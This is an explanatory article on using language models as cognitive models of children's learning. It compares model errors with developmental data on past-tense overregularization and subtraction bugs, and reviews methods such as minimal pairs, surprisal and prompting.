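# Language models as cognitive models of human learners: how to compare model errors with developmental data

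## What does it mean to use a language model as a model of a learner?

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a sentence and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Very large ones run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists, linguists and education researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people who are learning, such as a toddler picking up English grammar or a ten-year-old doing subtraction. These researchers often argue from the mistakes a model makes. If it goes wrong where children go wrong, it may be learning or reasoning the way they do.

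Training works by guessing. The program predicts each word in a large body of text from the words before it, and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to make the next guess a little better. What comes out is a base model, which can only continue whatever text it receives. Multiplying the word-by-word probabilities gives a probability for a whole string:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

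A language model can assign a probability to any string, grammatical or not, as Shah and Varma (2025) point out in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*. This makes a model convenient to experiment on, because a researcher can compare the probabilities of "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" without prompting it for a judgment. Linguists call two sentences that differ in only one feature a minimal pair. For single words, the usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. With base-2 logarithms, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10.

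Most language models the public uses are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests. This extra training generally rewards correct and helpful answers, but a model of a child has to be able to get things wrong. Companies also disclose little about their tuning methods. Shah and Varma note that when a commercial model does match human behavior, it is hard to tell why.

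A cognitive model is a working system that researchers propose as an account of how people learn or think, and judge by how well it reproduces what people do. The entry on computational models of language learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) separates predictive models from explanatory ones. Researchers build predictive models to be accurate, for instance about the age at which children learn particular words. An explanatory model may fit the data less closely, but it shows which mechanism could produce a pattern, such as the period in which children who used to say "went" start saying "goed". Psychologists built their older models for this kind of work. Language models came out of engineering, and most were not designed to resemble a child, so researchers have to find any resemblance by experiment.

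### Learner, performer or role-player

Researchers do at least three different things with language models under this heading, and the literature often runs them together.

To use a language model as a model of a learner, researchers train a small model from scratch on something like the language a child hears. Commercial models are unsuitable because they train on trillions of words, while a child has heard roughly 50 million by the age of five, according to the figures that Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) cite in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. The main venue for this work is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that caps the training text at 100 million words, or 10 million in its smaller track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. The largest part of the standard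 English corpus, 28.4 million words, comes from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and the adults around them. Children's stories supply another 25.5 million words and film subtitles 21.8 million, and most of the rest is Simple English Wikipedia and recorded conversation. Entrants also submit checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, at every million words up to ten million and then at wider intervals. Researchers can use these to compare how the model and a child learn over time.

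Most people who want this kind of model are theorists of language acquisition. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear is compatible with endlessly many grammars, so children must have innate constraints specific to language. If a network with no built-in grammar learned English syntax from as much English as a child hears, that would weaken the argument. Bazin and colleagues distinguish this "proof of concept" from a more ambitious project, reverse-engineering, in which researchers claim that the model performs the same computations as the child. A proof of concept requires only a learner that succeeds without the disputed constraints. Reverse-engineering also requires realistic learning conditions and a model whose behavior depends on them.

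They judge that neither project has succeeded yet. The best model they review scored 86 percent on BLiMP, a standard test of 67,000 minimal pairs, after training on 100 million words; people score close to 90. On harder constructions, such as forming questions, small models score barely above chance. Models of one type scored the same on BLiMP whether they had trained on CHILDES or on Wikipedia, which is odd if they are supposed to learn as infants do. Models can also process more words than the cap suggests, because BabyLM allows about ten passes through the training text. A model in the larger track can therefore take in a billion words, twenty times the five-year-old's total.

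Other researchers treat the **model as a performer**, testing a finished model regardless of how it was trained. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?* (Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of generated arithmetic word problems that differ in one feature known to make problems harder for children, and checked whether that feature also lowered the accuracy of models such as LLaMA2 and GPT-4 Turbo. In one set, half the problems contained a sentence like "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice", and the other half gave the same fact as "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob". The second wording is harder for a child who has to subtract to find Bob's share. A study like this makes a claim about the profile of difficulty, meaning which problems are harder than others. It makes no claim about how the model learned arithmetic, and adults probably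 wrote most of its training text.

If the model's error profile matches children's, researchers can use the model for cheap pilot studies. They could try two hundred candidate problems on it in an afternoon and take the promising ones to a school. Opedal and colleagues give the cost of collecting data from people as one reason for wanting such models. But researchers must first establish the match with real children for each type of problem.

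The quickest way to model a learner is to ask a capable language model to role-play one. A typical prompt, used in *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024), gives the conversation so far and tells the model that it is an English-speaking child of a given age in months. Developers of tutoring software have the most use for this method. Real students are slow and hard to recruit in large numbers, as Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, so developers have AI tutors practise on simulated ones. Simulation can also be the ethical choice. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) describes simulated children that probe chatbots for unsafe replies, which it would be wrong to ask a real child to do.

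The model has too much knowledge for a child, and telling it to act like a ten-year-old does not remove that knowledge. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), fifth-graders answered 68.7 percent of the questions correctly, while six models told to act as fifth-graders scored between 95.6 and 98.5 percent. Opedal and colleagues also tried a child persona on their word problems, and it had little effect.

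Matching a particular student's mistake is even harder. Scarlatos and colleagues tested models on real online tutoring sessions in middle-school mathematics. Where the student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple role-play prompt made the same error about 2 percent of the time. A much smaller model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on real student turns did so about 8 percent of the time. Two percent is low, though the test is severe because nobody knows how often the same student would repeat the same error.

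In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a student's faulty working with the final answer hidden and told them to continue in the same way. Even with worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the correct answer 71 percent of the time. In another part of the study, a model had to invent a mistake that would give the wrong answer 4 to a problem about plastic spoons. It solved the problem correctly, got 10, and then subtracted 6 without justification. A small fine-tuned model was better at continuing the faulty working, reaching the intended wrong answer in 70 percent of cases. An older language model generated most of the student work in this dataset, so the result is stronger evidence about following flawed reasoning than about real pupils.

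A finding about one of these uses seldom applies to another. A chatbot's poor imitation of a ten-year-old is no evidence about how a small network learns from CHILDES, and a large model that fails on the same word problems as children need not have learned arithmetic in a similar order. The standards also differ. A tutoring company may be satisfied with a simulated student that makes the same mistakes as real students for different reasons, but a theory of learning has to get the reasons right.

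### Why errors are better evidence than correct answers

A child can find that 52 − 27 = 25 in many ways, such as borrowing from the tens, counting up from 27, remembering the answer, or using a calculator. A correct answer hardly helps to tell these methods apart. A child who writes 35 may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever was on top (7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3).

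Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, drew on a catalogue of dozens of such faulty procedures, or "bugs", compiled from thousands of pupils' subtraction tests. A bug in their sense predicts which problems a child will get wrong, and it also predicts the digits that the child will write. That second prediction is where the evidence lies. An answer favors mechanism A over mechanism B by the ratio

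$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid A)}{P(\text{answer} \mid B)}$$

and for a correct answer this ratio is close to 1 whenever both mechanisms usually work. For the answer 35 it is large if A is the smaller-from-larger bug and B is ordinary borrowing with an occasional slip, because slips scatter over many different wrong answers.

However, an answer of 35 to 52 − 27 does not show that a child has the smaller-from-larger bug. A child who adds ten to the 2 but forgets to take one from the 5 also writes 35, since 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3. When a problem requires borrowing and its units digits differ by *d*, the first bug gives *d* in the units column and the second gives 10 − *d*, so they agree only when *d* is 5. Brown and VanLehn illustrate the smaller-from-larger bug with 81 − 38, which does distinguish the two. The first bug gives 57, the second gives 53, and the correct answer is 43. An argument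 from errors therefore depends heavily on the choice of problems. With 58 − 23, both bugs give the right answer, so the problem cannot detect either one.

Longer problems make it more likely that different bugs will give different answers. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) ran their collection of bugs on a single subtraction, 15300 − 9522, and printed more than twenty results, but warned that distinct bugs can still produce the same answer. Ikram and colleagues make the same point about word problems, where several misreadings may lead to the same wrong number.

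The remedy is to look at many answers from the same learner. Brown and VanLehn would not say that a bug existed until it generated the answers to an entire test. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) applies a similar standard to role-playing models. It treats a misconception as a systematic and persistent pattern of reasoning, so a simulated one should persist through the conversation. If a model writes 35 once but borrows correctly as soon as the tutor hints at doubt, it has not reproduced the child's bug.

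### The three stages of a comparison

Shah and Varma divide any comparison between a model and people into three stages, and the subtraction example can go through all of them.

The researcher first adapts the child's task into a form the model can process. The child had a worksheet with 52 printed above 27, but a text model gets a line of characters, "52 − 27 =". This can change the task. Here, it removes the columns, which encourage the error.

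A language model produces probabilities and text, while the data on children consist of written answers, spoken words, choices or looking times. A linking hypothesis is the assumption that connects the two. One possible hypothesis is that the probability the model gives to an answer, such as "35", corresponds to the share of children who write it. Studies of reading commonly assume that words with higher surprisal take longer to read. A linking hypothesis may be false or hold only in some cases. For example, surprisal underestimates how much people slow down in sentences that lead them to a wrong reading partway through.

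The last step is to measure how well the model's results fit the human data. With a coarse measure, the two can appear to match when they don't, as when a model and a class of children both score 70 percent but fail on different problems. A good fit on one test may also be a coincidence, or may occur because the test was in the model's training text, which is why Shah and Varma want several experiments on each phenomenon.

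They argue that if the assumptions at every stage are reasonable, researchers are justified in using the model to predict what people will do. They rank prediction above explanation, which not everyone who studies children would do. The OECS entry says that however accurate a model is, its fit can never prove that people use the same mechanism, because different mechanisms can turn the same input into the same output. For example, two different subtraction bugs turn 52 − 27 into 35.

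## What do children's errors look like as data?

Researchers record children's mistakes in several ways, and what counts as an error depends on the method. Errors in a transcript come from things the child chose to say, while errors on a school test come from answers the child had to give. An error rate therefore means little unless we know how researchers collected the data.

### Where the data come from

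Recorded speech, such as the transcripts in CHILDES, is the most natural source of data on children's errors. Brian MacWhinney and Catherine Snow founded the archive in the 1980s, and it now covers dozens of languages, with the best coverage in English. The transcripts include adults' speech, so researchers can check whether a child who says "goed" has been hearing "went". However, they can't show what a child knows but had no occasion to say. For *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004) recorded one boy, Brian, for 330 hours between the ages of two and four. He used "drink" in the past tense only once in the recordings and got it wrong, so they can't show whether he said "drank" at other times.

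Parents hear far more of their children's speech than recordings capture. The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories are checklists on which parents tick the words their child understands or says; the main forms cover ages 8 to 30 months. Wordbank, an open database, pools the forms of tens of thousands of children. Researchers can use it to plot the share of children who say "dog" at each age and find the word's age of acquisition, the age at which that share reaches half. But a tick records only that a child says something, so a parent who has heard "foots" once ticks the same box as a parent who hears it every day. As Maslen and colleagues note, parent reports can therefore show that toddlers get a larger share of their irregular nouns wrong than of their irregular verbs, but not how often they make these errors.

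Experimenters can elicit a form that children rarely say by setting up a sentence that needs it. Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2018), in *Children's Acquisition of the English Past-Tense*, showed children cartoons of animals doing odd things. The experimenter explained that the duck likes to "bredge" and bredges every day, then began a sentence about what he did yesterday and let the child finish it. No child could have memorized the past tense of "bredge", so the answer shows how children form one. The team collected 2,880 responses from 72 children, using 40 invented verbs. They excluded responses that were not past-tense forms, such as "bredge" on its own.

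Young children may understand forms that they do not yet say. In a picture-choice task, a child hears "the cats" and points to one of two pictures. A child who guesses will be right half the time, and the experimenter's choice of pictures limits which errors are possible. With children too young to point reliably, researchers measure how long they look at each picture, which gives a share of looking time rather than right or wrong answers. A toddler might look at the correct picture 58 percent of the time, and some of that may reflect a preference for cats. Researchers have to average over many trials and children before they can interpret the figure.

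School tests produce the most data. Written answers show the digits the child wrote, while multiple-choice answers show only which wrong option, or distractor, the child picked. Published results often leave out even the distractor and report only the percentage of pupils who answered correctly.

### How often do children say "goed"?

Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", and about 180 do not. When a child applies the regular pattern to one of the exceptions, linguists call it overregularization. People have commented on these errors for over a century, and the rate is still in dispute. The usual definition is

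$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{overregularized forms}}{\text{overregularized forms} + \text{correct irregular past forms}}$$

In *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and colleagues calculated how often children make overregularization errors, such as "goed", from 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances by 83 children. The median rate was 2.5 percent. Children made these errors at a roughly constant rate from age two into the school years, after an extended period of using the same forms correctly.

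One explanation for errors such as "goed" is that the child's memory fails. On this account, a child stores "went" in memory and also has a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. Retrieving "went" blocks the rule. Because a young child's memories are weak, retrieval sometimes fails, and the child applies the rule and says "goed" despite knowing "went". In support of this, the more often a parent used an irregular form, the less often the child overregularized it.

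Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, accepted that overall rates of overregularization are low but denied that this settles anything. He favored a competition account, in which a child treats "goed" and "went" as equally acceptable until they have heard "went" often enough to prefer it. His main argument was that transcripts capture too little of a child's speech to show this process reliably. Researchers recorded a boy, Adam, for about 45 minutes a week. If Adam talked for 40 hours a week, they recorded about a fiftieth of what he said, and he may have used a verb 250 times if it appears five times in the transcripts. He could have overregularized a common verb like "see" many times and settled on the correct form within a few weeks, with hardly any of the errors recorded.

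Common verbs also dominate the error rate when researchers pool all the words together. Adam's overall rate was 3.6 percent, but it was 54 percent for the 22 of his 53 irregular verbs that appeared one to nine times in his transcripts. Marcus and colleagues had excluded such verbs because a single error changes a verb's score so much. Maratsos replied, correctly, that an average over many verbs is more reliable than the score of any one of them. But some of these errors may date from before Adam had learned the irregular form, in which case they would not be a problem for the memory account.

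The records of another boy, Abe, are better evidence, because he made more errors (24 percent overall) and because Maratsos could follow single verbs over time. For eight of the fifteen irregular verbs recorded most often, errors declined to zero only slowly, after Abe had used the correct form. Errors on "see" were frequent for five months. Three verbs, including "come", showed no clear improvement by the time the recordings stopped, when Abe was five, and he hardly ever got another three wrong. Only "fall" followed the pattern that the memory account predicts, with errors until the first "fell" and very few afterwards. Marcus and colleagues had called the same records "chaotic". Abe is a single child with an unusually high error rate, so his records show that long periods of error can happen, but not that they are typical.

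Averaging can hide such periods completely. Suppose researchers record ten children for 24 months and capture 50 irregular past forms per child per month. Each child has one two-month period in which 40 percent of these forms are wrong, and makes no other errors. Over the two years, each child makes 40 errors in 1,200 attempts, a rate of 3.3 percent. If no two children's error periods overlap, averaging across the children month by month gives a rate of 4 percent (20 errors in 500 attempts) in twenty of the months and zero in the other four. The averaged graph shows a low, nearly constant error rate that no individual child had.

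Brian's recordings were dense enough to test this, since they captured 8 to 10 percent of his speech. His overall error rate was 7.8 percent, but it reached 43.5 percent in one batch of seven recordings made shortly before his third birthday. Over the two years he said "went" 192 times and "goed" or a similar form 11 times, an error rate of 5.4 percent. All 11 errors fell within two months in which he said "went" only 35 times, so the rate for that period was 24 percent. By then his mother had said "went" more than a thousand times in the recordings, which suggests that he had heard it perhaps ten thousand times. Maslen and colleagues find it hard to believe that his memory of the word was still too weak to prevent the errors. They concede that "went" is a special case, because it sounds nothing like "go".

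Sparse recordings can also hide a difference between two kinds of error. Marcus's *Children's overregularization of English plurals* (1995) found that ten children made errors like "foots" 8.5 percent of the time, not significantly different from their rate for verbs. Brian's overall rates for nouns and verbs were also close (5.6 and 7.8 percent), but his noun errors began three months earlier and were more frequent until his verb errors overtook them.

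The overregularization rate also depends on which forms are counted. If a child talking about yesterday says "ate" 40 times, "eated" 10 times and plain "eat" 50 times, the standard formula gives 20 percent because it ignores the 50 uses of "eat". Counting them as attempts would give 10 percent overregularization, or 60 percent errors of any kind. Verbs like "put" are hard to score because the past tense looks the same as the present. Marcus and colleagues scored every "put" about the past as correct, while Maratsos left such verbs out. *Errors of redundancy in child English and beyond* (Hein, Driemel and colleagues, 2023) treats "ated" as a separate kind of error from "eated" because it marks the past twice. One child, Brian, said "droved" ten times. If retrieving "drove" blocks the rule that adds "-ed", he should never have said "droved" unless he took "drove" for a present-tense verb, and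 he already knew "drive".

Different methods can give conflicting evidence about what causes the errors. Marcus and colleagues found that, in everyday speech, children made errors no more often on irregular verbs that sound like many regular ones than on other irregular verbs. Blything and colleagues found that children were more likely to add "-ed" to an invented verb if it sounded like existing regular verbs. Both findings may be true, since the first concerns familiar verbs and the second concerns new ones. But a model that reproduces one finding would fail to match the other if a researcher tested it on the wrong kind of verb.

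The evidence supports a low average error rate, with short periods of frequent error for at least some children and verbs. A model that produced "goed" 40 percent of the time for a brief stretch of its training would resemble Brian much more than the 1992 median.

### Bugs and slips in subtraction

A wrong answer in subtraction can come from a bug, which is a faulty procedure, or from a slip, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5, which people make even when they know the procedure well (VanLehn, 1983, *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*). In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton proposed describing each bug as the correct procedure with a small change, such as a missing step. Burton then wrote Debuggy, a program that searches for a set of bugs that reproduces a pupil's answers to a whole test.

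Two bugs can give the same wrong answer even on a three-digit problem. A pupil with Borrow-Across-Zero skips any zero and borrows from the next digit to its left, while a pupil with Always-Borrow-Left always borrows from the leftmost digit of the number.

| Problem | Correct answer | Borrow-Across-Zero | Always-Borrow-Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 − 19 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 305 − 117 | 188 | 98 | 98 |
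| 365 − 109 | 256 | 256 | 166 |
| 4305 − 1117 | 3188 | 3098 | 1298 |

One pupil skips zeros when borrowing, and another always borrows from the leftmost digit. In 305 − 117, both turn the 5 into 15, write 8 in the units column, and reduce the 3 to 2. In the tens column, 0 − 1 needs another borrow, so they reduce the 2 to 1 and write 9. That leaves 1 − 1 = 0 in the hundreds column, so both answer 98 instead of 188. Their answers differ on 365 − 109, where the top number has no zero to skip. The first pupil borrows correctly from the 6 and gets 256, while the second borrows from the 3 and gets 166. On some other problems, both pupils are wrong but give different answers.

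VanLehn attributes Always-Borrow-Left to the examples used to teach borrowing. Every curriculum he knew of introduced it with two-digit problems like 65 − 19, where the next digit to the left is also the leftmost one. A pupil who generalizes from those examples can't tell whether the teacher meant to borrow from the next digit or the leftmost one.

Brown and VanLehn wanted a theory that would generate the bugs children have without generating absurd ones they never have. They suggested that a pupil with a gap in the procedure gets stuck (an impasse) and then improvises a way to carry on (a repair). For example, a pupil who has never learned to borrow from a zero may try to solve 305 − 117 by skipping the step she cannot do and adding ten to the 5 anyway, which gives 198. Or she may avoid borrowing in that column by taking 5 from 7, which gives 192. Because the same gap produces both answers,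 she could give different answers on different days. VanLehn calls this bug migration, and reports that the theory predicted it before anyone had noticed it in the data.

Migration was common. VanLehn analyzed the tests of 134 third-graders by hand and judged that 46 percent knew the correct procedure and made only slips. Another 26 percent had stable bugs during the test, 10 percent switched between bugs, and 10 percent made no errors. He could not analyze the errors of the remaining 8 percent. He also compared the tests of 67 pupils on two consecutive days, without teaching in between. Of the 28 who made more than slips and whose errors he could analyze, only three kept the same bugs. Twelve got stuck in the same places but improvised differently, and thirteen had sticking points that appeared or disappeared overnight.

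Programs are worse than human analysts at diagnosing children's errors. Debuggy found a set of bugs that explained 375 of 1,147 tests. Many of the others contained only slips or no errors, but it could not explain about a third. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) estimates that such programs fail for about half of the children they analyze. Few of VanLehn's pupils made exactly the same mistake every day, so a simulated pupil who does may illustrate a bug well but is unlike most of them.

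### What to check before using a dataset

A researcher who plans to compare a model with children needs answers to these questions first:

- How wide are the age bins? Brian's first past-tense error came at 2 years 5 months and his peak six months later, so a dataset that treats two-year-olds as one group would lose the rise. Even a school year can be too wide. VanLehn found bugs in over half of pupils early in third grade, and in about a quarter of them late in the year.
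- Did the researchers follow the same children, or test different children at each age? Only a longitudinal study, which follows the same children, can show a child getting "went" right, then wrong, then right again. Cross-sectional data, such as Blything and colleagues' four age groups, give differences between ages and nobody's individual path.
- Are there results for each item, or only averages? Brian's error rate averaged 1.85 percent on his four most frequent irregular verbs and 23.1 percent on the 29 rarest. A model could match his overall rate and fail on the wrong verbs.
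- Is it production or comprehension? Children under two can form plurals of new words, yet toddlers show only limited understanding of the plural ending when they have no other cue to number. *Children's Expressive and Receptive Knowledge of the English Regular Plural* therefore tested both abilities in the same 52 children, aged 24 to 36 months.
- How reliable are the data? Two coders agreed on 91 percent of Brian's past-tense forms, which is good, but it says nothing about whether a second set of recordings would give the same rates. The less the children's data agree with themselves, the lower the best fit that any model could reach (the noise ceiling).
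- Which languages do they cover? In the set of 4,253 English verbs that Blything and colleagues used to measure similarity, 4,035 were regular. German has several common plural endings, and none dominates to that degree, so a theory built on "goed" may not carry over.
- Do adults show the same effect? If they do, a model that shares it may simply resemble the adults who wrote its training text. Overregularization is useful here because, as Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, points out, parents almost never do it. There are exceptions. Maslen and colleagues had to drop "leaf" from their count because Brian's mother so often used the regular plural herself.

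## How do you put a child's task to a model and read off its answer?

A child can respond by speaking, pointing, looking at a picture or writing down a number, but a language model only assigns probabilities to text. Researchers therefore have to decide which of the model's quantities corresponds to the child's response. They mostly choose among five, each with its own linking hypothesis.

| Method | What the researcher computes | What it usually stands for in people |
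|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | Which of two sentences has the higher probability | A judgment that one sentence sounds better |
| Option scoring | The probability of each answer, given the question | The share of people who pick that answer |
| Surprisal | The negative log probability of each word | Reading time, or effort at that word |
| Similarity | How close the model's internal vectors for two words are | Similarity ratings, or the time it takes to compare two things |
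| Prompting | The text the model produces in reply to a question | A spoken or written answer |

### Minimal pairs and answer options

With a minimal pair, the researcher computes the probability of both sentences and counts the model as correct if

$$\log P(\text{grammatical sentence}) > \log P(\text{ungrammatical sentence})$$

Guessing between two options gives a score of 50 percent. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) gave such pairs to small models they trained on transcripts from the homes of children aged 6 to 36 months. Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the team kept only test items whose tokens all appeared in the transcripts. A small GPT-2 model trained on the speech of all 20 families, about 2.8 million tokens, got 67 percent of the grammar pairs right. It scored 50 percent on pairs that test everyday knowledge, where one scenario is plausible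 and the other isn't.

Word frequency can determine a model's result on a sentence pair meant to test grammar. A model may assign a higher probability to "the dogs bark" than to "the dogs barks" only because "bark" is the more common word. Researchers usually guard against this by adding the reverse pair, "the dog barks" and "the dog bark". A model that scores "bark" higher only because it is common will then get one pair right and the other wrong.

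For a multiple-choice question *q*, the researcher scores each answer *a* by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1 \dots a_{t-1})$$

Long answers are at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the total probability. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. The short option has the higher total (0.01 against 0.0081), but the long one has the higher average per token (0.3 against 0.1). Averaging therefore corrects for length. Another correction is to subtract the score each option gets without the question, so that common phrases lose their advantage. These methods can select different answers from the same model, so a researcher who tries them all and reports the one that best fits the children's data learns very little.

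To compare a model with a whole class, the researcher can divide each option's probability by the total for all the options. If "35" gets a quarter of the total, the researcher predicts that a quarter of the children will choose it. Including the options in the prompt can also change how closely the model matches students.

### Surprisal and similarity

*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) treats a word's surprisal, measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), as the model's equivalent of human reading time. The assumption comes from surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s. In the theory's standard form, the effort of processing a word rises linearly with its surprisal, so an increase from 2 bits to 4 adds as much effort as an increase from 10 to 12.

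A model's tokens often don't match whole words. Shah and Varma point out that some models split "Nine" into "N" and "ine". The standard remedy is to add the surprisals of the pieces. If "N" has probability 1/64 and "ine" has probability 1/2 after "N", the word's surprisal is 6 + 1 = 7 bits.

Short contexts are a harder problem, because surprisal may then reflect little more than how common the word is. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) compares surprisal with the age at which Spanish-speaking children learn words, and places some of the words in a fixed carrier sentence. It therefore tests whether surprisal still predicts age of learning once frequency is held constant. Two of its three models also fill in gaps using the words on both sides, whereas a child listening to a sentence has heard only the words before the gap.

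Similarity does not use the output probabilities. The model represents each word internally as a long list of numbers, or vector, and researchers usually compare two vectors *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

People take longer to say which of 8 and 9 is larger than to compare 2 and 9. Shah and colleagues reproduced this effect in 2023 by assuming that the more similar a model's vectors for two numbers are, the longer the comparison takes. This links the angle between two vectors to a response time, and Shah and Varma warn that when the link is so indirect, it is unclear whether the model explains the human data at all. Comparing vectors also requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give. If a word is split into several tokens, the researcher must decide which vector represents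 it.

### Why asking a model can give a different answer

The simplest method is to ask the model a question such as "Is this sentence grammatical?", followed by the sentence, and record whether it answers yes or no. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared such answers with probabilities measured directly from the same models. The answers were generally worse, and they agreed less with the direct measurements the further the prompt departed from plain next-word prediction.

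The two methods measure different things. The probability of "the keys is on the table" depends on how well the model has learned English agreement. The probability of "yes" after a question about that sentence also depends on whether the model can follow the question and connect it to the sentence, and on any general preference for "yes". A model might give the correct verb twenty times the probability of the wrong one and still call both sentences grammatical. Hu and Levy conclude that failing this kind of prompt does not show that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes a related point about small models.

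Like a language model, a three-year-old who always says "the keys are" may not know how to answer when asked whether a sentence is good. The fair way to test the model therefore depends on what the child did. Reading the model's probabilities directly is a better match for spontaneous speech or looking times, while a prompt may be closer if the child also had to understand a question and answer it.

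Later work has found human-like behavior by prompting models, but the behavior is fragile. Lam, Zeng and colleagues, in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, examined verbs like "frighten", which lead people to expect that one particular person caused the event. People follow different patterns when they use pronouns after such verbs and when they interpret them. Some instruction-tuned models showed the same difference, depending on their size and the prompt. Because such a result depends on the prompt as well as the model, a researcher should try several wordings before attributing it to the model.

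The method of choosing the model's output also affects which errors appear. Suppose that for 52 − 27 the model gives "25" a probability of 60 percent and "35" 30 percent. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it will answer 25 every time and appear to make no errors. If the researcher samples 100 answers in proportion to their probabilities, about 30 will be 35. Sampling is also the main way to estimate probabilities when a company does not reveal them, though it cannot recover the probability of a long sentence that the model would almost never write. However, 100 samples are not equivalent to 100 pupils, because a child with a subtraction bug tends to make related errors across a test, while separate samples may have no such connection.

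### Six findings about how children process sentences

If children's difficulties with sentences come from the language they have heard, a model trained on similar language should assign high surprisal where children have trouble. Huang, Levy and Huang (2025), in *Surprisal and developmental sentence processing*, tested this on six established findings about children. They trained their models on developmentally realistic data and used surprisal to measure processing effort.

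Some of the six were cases in which children and adults behave differently. These are the most informative, because a model that merely resembled adults would fail to match the children. Yacovone, Shafto and colleagues (2021), in *Word vs. World Knowledge*, describe a well-known example. "You can tickle the frog with the feather" can mean using a feather to tickle the frog, or tickling the frog that has a feather. Adults consider whether the scene has two frogs, only one of them with a feather, but five-year-olds seem to ignore this.

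Children are also more likely than adults to keep their first interpretation of a sentence when later words contradict it. Psychologists usually attribute this to immature executive function, the ability to control attention and override a first response. In *The (Un)Surprising Kindergarten Path*, Ovans, Huang and Feldman asked whether the statistics of child-directed speech could explain it instead.

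Huang and colleagues' models correctly predicted four of the six findings but failed in cases involving thematic roles or pragmatic knowledge. Thematic roles are the parts that people and things play in an event. In "the dog was chased by the cat", the cat does the chasing even though the dog comes first. Pragmatic knowledge covers what a speaker is likely to mean in a given situation. Huang says that text-based models either do not learn human-like world knowledge and thematic roles or do not use them as people do. We cannot determine from surprisal alone which of these two very different failures occurred.

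Small models also showed a weakness in pragmatics on another test. A benchmark in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* adapts a study of whether children notice violations of Gricean maxims, the expectations that speakers will be truthful, relevant and so on. Models trained on up to 100 million words did worse than children and worse than a large model trained on 3 trillion tokens. More text seems to help, but children manage with far less of it, and they can see what people are talking about.

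The four successes are modest evidence for the view that exposure explains children's processing. If each prediction was only about which of two conditions is harder, random guessing would get at least four of six right about one time in three. Huang and colleagues do not name the six findings or the training corpus in their published abstract, so readers can't yet check how demanding the predictions were.

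### Surprisal does not explain rereading

Surprisal may not capture all the difficulty that people have, even when a model's expectations resemble theirs. The best test so far is with adults. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026) compared the eye movements of 368 people with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. Many of these sets came from related models, including 152 from eight Pythia models, each at nineteen points in its training.

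Many of the sentences were garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation and then force them to revise it. In one, "Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation", most readers first take "the file" as the thing the suspect changed, until "deserves" rules that out. The control sentence had a comma after "changed", which prevents the mistake.

Timkey and colleagues used 40 ordinary sentences from news, magazines and fiction to estimate how much each extra bit of surprisal affects reading, allowing for a word's length, frequency and position. They then used that estimate to predict the garden-path effects. If surprisal explains difficulty in every kind of sentence, the same estimate should hold for both ordinary and garden-path sentences.

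It held only when readers kept moving forward. The table shows the extra processing difficulty of the ambiguous sentences at the word that reveals the mistake and at the next word, averaged over three garden-path constructions.

| Measure | Readers, revealing word | Closest model | Readers, next word | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
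| Increase in backward eye movements | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Time on the word plus rereading, after a backward movement | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The forward times also had an exception, a construction in which readers slowed by 33 ms at the next word, three times the prediction. But the gap in rereading was much larger, and no change to the models closed it. Limiting their memory or giving them explicit grammatical structure made little difference, and larger models with more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue more generally that mainstream models are becoming less useful for studying human prediction.

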